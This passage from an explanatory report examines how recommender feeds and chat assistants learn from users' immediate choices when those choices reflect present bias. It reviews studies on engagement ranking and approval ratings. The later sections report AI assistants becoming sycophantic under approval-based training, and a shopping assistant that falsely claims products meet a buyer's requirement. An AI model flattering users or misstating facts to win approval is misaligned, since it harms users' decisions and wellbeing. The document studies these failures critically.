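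Such training changes how raters report their preferences without measuring a bias. It could still reduce a bias's effect, for example by teaching raters to consider how an answer will affect the user next month. But raters who judge someone else's situation feel none of the immediate discomfort or temptation. Their judgments are more like plans than choices made in the moment, so they don't show what the user would do.

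### What advance choices and forecasts would add

The table compares these signals with the data economists collect.

| Extra data | What it helps to measure | Could it reveal present bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Strength of preference at the moment of choice | Not alone, but perhaps alongside advance choices |
| Agreement among raters | Which comparisons are clear-cut | No, if raters share the bias |
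| Rater training | Nothing directly; it makes raters follow a known rule | No |
| Tasks with known rewards | How a person turns rewards into actions | Yes, if the rewards come from another source |
| Advance choices | What a person wants when all consequences are later | Yes, if taste shocks can be ruled out or averaged out |
| Forecasts | What a person expects to do | Only β̂, and only alongside advance choices |
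| Prices for incentives | How much a person values changing their own behavior | β̂, and β when combined with forecasts and behavior |

None of the experiments in this section gave a reward learner people's advance choices or their forecasts of their own behavior. The snack study came closest, since participants rated every food before choosing, but the researchers used the ratings only to describe the options.

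The calculation would be simple. Suppose a system knows that exercising has an immediate value of −6 to a user and that staying home has a value of 0. The user agrees to go 77 percent of the time when asked the day before, but goes only 23 percent of the time. Under the usual choice rule, the value of going is 1.2 in advance and −1.2 on the day. This gives two equations, β(b − 6) = 1.2 and βb − 6 = −1.2, where b is the later benefit. The only solution is β = 0.6 and b = 8. If the user also predicts that they will go 60 percent of the time, β̂ is 0.8.

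The system would have the same weaknesses as revision designs. The unbiased person with the twisted ankle from the introduction would say yes 88 percent of the time and go 27 percent of the time, from which the system would calculate a β of 0.5 and a benefit of 10. Differences in noise cause errors too. If the biased user's plans were half as noisy as their choices on the day, the user would say yes in advance 92 percent of the time, and a system that assumed equal noise would put β at 0.4 and the benefit at 12. Response times might help with the noise problem, because people who choose consistently out of caution tend to be slow, while those with a strong preference tend to be fast.

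## Evidence from feeds and assistants in use

Social media feeds and chat assistants already learn from the immediate choices of very large numbers of people. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Ranking by engagement assumes that people want whatever holds their attention, much as a host might keep refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it.

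### A model of scrolling

The potato chip example comes from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), which shows how a platform can fail to make users happy even if that is its only aim. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically keeps scrolling. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling.

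Suppose each post is worth 3 units while the user is still interested and nothing afterward, and the time it takes is always worth 1 unit elsewhere. After each post, the user is still interested with probability q, and the impulsive self wants another post with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". On average, the user reads 1/(1 − q) posts they want and then p/(1 − p) posts they don't. The value of a visit is therefore

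(3 − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

| Feed | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Total | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

When a platform moves from the top row to the third, sessions grow from two posts to five, but the value of a visit falls from 4 to 1. If p rises above 0.8, the value of a visit becomes negative and the user abruptly quits. The platform's tests would have shown steady gains until then. A user who underestimated p would keep coming back.

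The last two feeds have the same average session length, but one is worth seven times as much to the user. Recording more sessions would not distinguish them, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. Moreishness is not always harmful. If making posts more gripping also raised their value from 3 to 4, the second feed would be worth 5, more than the first.

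Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. On the very moreish feed, the average value peaks at three posts and is negative for sessions longer than eight. On the feed that stays interesting, the average value keeps rising with session length. A ten-post session is worth about −1.5 on the first feed and 14.5 on the second.

The model has no β. The researchers mention excessive weight on the present as one reason for such conflicts, but mindless scrolling would produce the same behavior. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count.

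### What algorithms learn from hurried choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied a different automatic tendency, favoring one's own group. They asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names signaled race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while people hurried by a fast-moving timer were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

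A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favoritism in their choices, hurried or unhurried. The algorithms trained on those choices still favored the men's own group, by 3.3 places with hurried choices and 1.9 with unhurried ones. Averaging over many choices can reveal a small shared tendency that random variation would otherwise hide. But the men showed slightly less favoritism when hurried, so this experiment is weak evidence that hurry was the cause.

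The researchers then had 662 American Facebook users rate how much they wanted to see posts in their News Feed. Among posts that users rated equally, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in friend suggestions, which users said they considered more carefully. A study of 200 users in India, which defined groups by religion, had similar results.

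This comparison fits the idea that algorithms inherit more bias from automatic choices, but the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to add that person. The clearest evidence of a gap between choices and wishes comes from 104 users whose recent activity the researchers recorded. Own-group posts made up 45 percent of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 51 percent of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 60 percent of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on.

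### Engagement and stated preferences

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they then asked the user whether they wanted to see others like it.

Users rated the tweets chosen for engagement slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

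Ranking the same tweets by stated preference reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. People may therefore favor their own political side out of considered preference and not only by reflex. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to rerank, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

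Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, went further and trained a recommendation system on stated ideals. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they "ideally" wanted to. From the answers they built two systems, one to predict new users' actual preferences and one to predict their ideal preferences, based on their reactions to 42 articles. Of the 6,488 people in the main experiment, 2,504 were assigned to one of these systems and would have received different recommendations from the other.

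| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay 19 percent more for the service based on ideals. This suggests a company could learn something useful by asking people about their ideals, although following those ideals would lose it some clicks. But each person received only one recommendation, and the researchers measured what people said they would pay or do, not whether they came back. People may also say they ideally want articles that sound respectable, then call those articles worthwhile for the same reason. Stating an ideal also differs somewhat from making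 a choice in advance, because the person doesn't have to live with the result.

### The effort of teaching an algorithm

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring posts they would rather not be shown. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the reflective self chooses whether to engage with a post and the impulsive self determines for how long.

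Suppose tempting posts are worth 8 units to a user and keep them on the feed for ten minutes, while calmer posts are worth 10 units and keep them for five. An algorithm that maximizes engagement will keep showing tempting posts unless the user refuses them. Suppose also that so many other users prefer tempting posts that only a clear refusal changes what this user sees. Refusing now instead of next time means giving up 8 units immediately to gain 10 at the next step. An unbiased user will do this if their discount factor per step, δ, is above 0.8, which Shirali expresses as looking about five interactions ahead. If the tempting posts were worth 9 units, the user would have to look ten interactions ahead.

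Present bias, which Shirali's model does not include, would make the task harder. A naive user with a β of 0.6 compares 8 units now with at most 6, so they put off refusing at every post. However much they care about the long run, the algorithm never learns what they want and counts their continued engagement as approval.

A button for signaling lack of interest can help. If pressing it takes 1 unit of effort, the user can press it and still accept just under half of the tempting posts. At that rate, tempting posts bring the platform no more viewing time than calmer ones. The immediate sacrifice falls from 8 units to about 5, and the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. With the button, a naive user with a β of 0.75 would act instead of procrastinating, but one with a β of 0.6 would still procrastinate. The calculation assumes that users know what each post is worth to them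 and that the algorithm interprets their behavior correctly, so real users may find the task harder.

### Approval as a training signal

Chat assistants are trained partly on ratings of their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

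OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results. It completed the release on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

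This episode shows that a worse product can pass a test based on immediate approval. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports more specific problems with another chatbot. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict approval favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers stopped training directly on predicted approval and used it only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers.

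*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was lower when a user showed signs of having already adopted or acted on a distorted value judgment, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. This suggests that approval can precede regret, but the study compared different conversations and did not follow the same users over time.

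### Ratings after the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings that simulated shoppers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after finding out whether their purchase met their needs. In one example, a shopper needed 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the products had it, while the other correctly said that none did.

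The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 real people, who had to buy a product that met a given requirement. Ratings were out of 5.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for a misleading assistant as for a more truthful one. The method works in simulation because the assistant's claims can change a shopper's expectations but not the simulated product. Even outcomes a language model makes up can help, as long as they do not depend on what the assistant told the shopper.

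But the participants erred because they believed something false, not because of present bias, and they learned the truth within the same session. When the conflict is between present and future, delayed ratings have the same weakness as regret, because people give them after the discomfort or temptation has passed.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that in real use, too, people's immediate assessments of an assistant's answers often differed from their later reflections. Some people will have learned that the advice was wrong, and others may have changed their priorities.

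### Present bias, flattery and error

Users can approve of flattery for several reasons. Suppose a flattering answer gives a user 2 units of pleasure now. The table shows three users who each give it a thumbs-up because its net value to them at that moment is 0.2.

| User | Actual later harm | Harm the user expects | β | Value now | Value now, if told the actual harm | Value in advance, if told the actual harm |
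|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Misinformed | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoys praise | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A company that wanted to know why people liked flattering answers could tell some users about an answer's flaws before they rated it. This would change the ratings of misinformed users but not those of present-biased users, who already know about the harm. The company could also ask some users in advance how candid the assistant should be, which would separate present-biased users from those who simply enjoy praise. It would still have to allow for taste shocks, since someone who asked for harsh criticism may want gentler answers after losing a job.

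A delayed rating alone would not distinguish these users. By then the pleasure is over, so even the user who was right to enjoy the praise may notice only its downsides.

Most existing evidence on sycophancy does not distinguish between these explanations either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to repair it. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and said they were more likely to return. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so some users may have been misinformed about their own situation.

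### Data that companies have or could collect

These results make return visits a less straightforward measure of value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so a change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away is a warning sign. But a user who doesn't recognize flattery may decide on reflection to return, and a user with a strong habit may return without reflecting.

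Return visits are also hard to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that they are rare and delayed, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. The researchers therefore looked for behavior within a session that predicts future visits, and found that how people engaged was a better predictor than how much they saw. This approach replaces one measure of engagement with a longer-term one, which is an improvement only if people return for good reasons.

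Companies could combine return visits with other evidence of the kinds economists use.

| Data | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | A choice made away from the content | Habit and flattery also bring people back |
| Limits and breaks that users set | Signs that people know they overuse a product | People accept limits for other reasons, and naive users refuse them |
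| Items saved for later | A choice made partly in advance | Saving costs nothing, and tastes change |
| Planned and actual time in the app | The gap between plans and behavior | Surprises also change plans |
| Forecasts of time in the app | How much of the gap people foresee | People may report hopes instead of expectations |
| Delayed ratings | Corrections to false expectations | Immediate pleasure and discomfort are over |

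A company can learn more from usage limits by tracking how people's use of them changes. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people add breaks to their feeds while the company is optimizing for engagement, the feed is probably becoming more moreish. Randomly assigned breaks would be better evidence because they do not depend on who asks for one. If many people leave at the break, they were probably staying on impulse, though some may have left because the interruption annoyed them.

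Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but companies don't need to survey everyone. Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users to predict which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want, then correcting the ranking for all users. If a company has no survey, they suggest comparing quick actions, such as lingering, with slower ones, such as commenting. The first method assumes that survey answers are unbiased, and the second assumes that the company knows how much more biased quick actions are than slow ones.

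### When the system changes its users

All these methods compare what someone wants at different times, so they work best if the system does not change those wants in between. The phone-use experiment found that using apps more in one period increases use in the next. Suppose a user plans to watch 30 minutes of video a day in January but watches 50. By June, habit has raised the plan to 45 minutes and viewing to 60. The gap has shrunk from 20 minutes to 15, so the company may conclude that its feed now suits the user better, even though the gap shrank only because the feed changed the user's plan.

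The long-run preference can't determine which plan should count, because both plans concern future viewing and β affects neither. The user might have objected in January to becoming someone who wants 45 minutes, but may be content in June.

Assistants may have similar effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an assistant for three weeks or were in a control group without one. People normally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI. On a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points weaker among those with a sycophantic assistant than among those with a neutral one. The effect was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, but it appeared early and lasted throughout. Statistically, feeling understood by the assistant accounted for more than half of it. A company that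 measured preferences only after those three weeks would see greater demand for AI advice and could mistake it for a preference users already had.

Not every system changes its users this way. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrew Guess and others in which changes to Facebook's and Instagram's ranking had no significant effect on hostility toward the other political side over periods of up to three months. Longer-term effects are harder to measure because the comparison group changes too. Even a feed that shows only recent posts from accounts a user follows reflects past recommendations, since people often follow accounts an algorithm has shown them.

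A company could detect some of these changes by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on an older version of its system and asking both them and users of the current version about their plans. If the two groups' plans diverged, the company would know that its system was responsible. It would still have to decide whether to serve the preferences people had before the change or the ones they have now.
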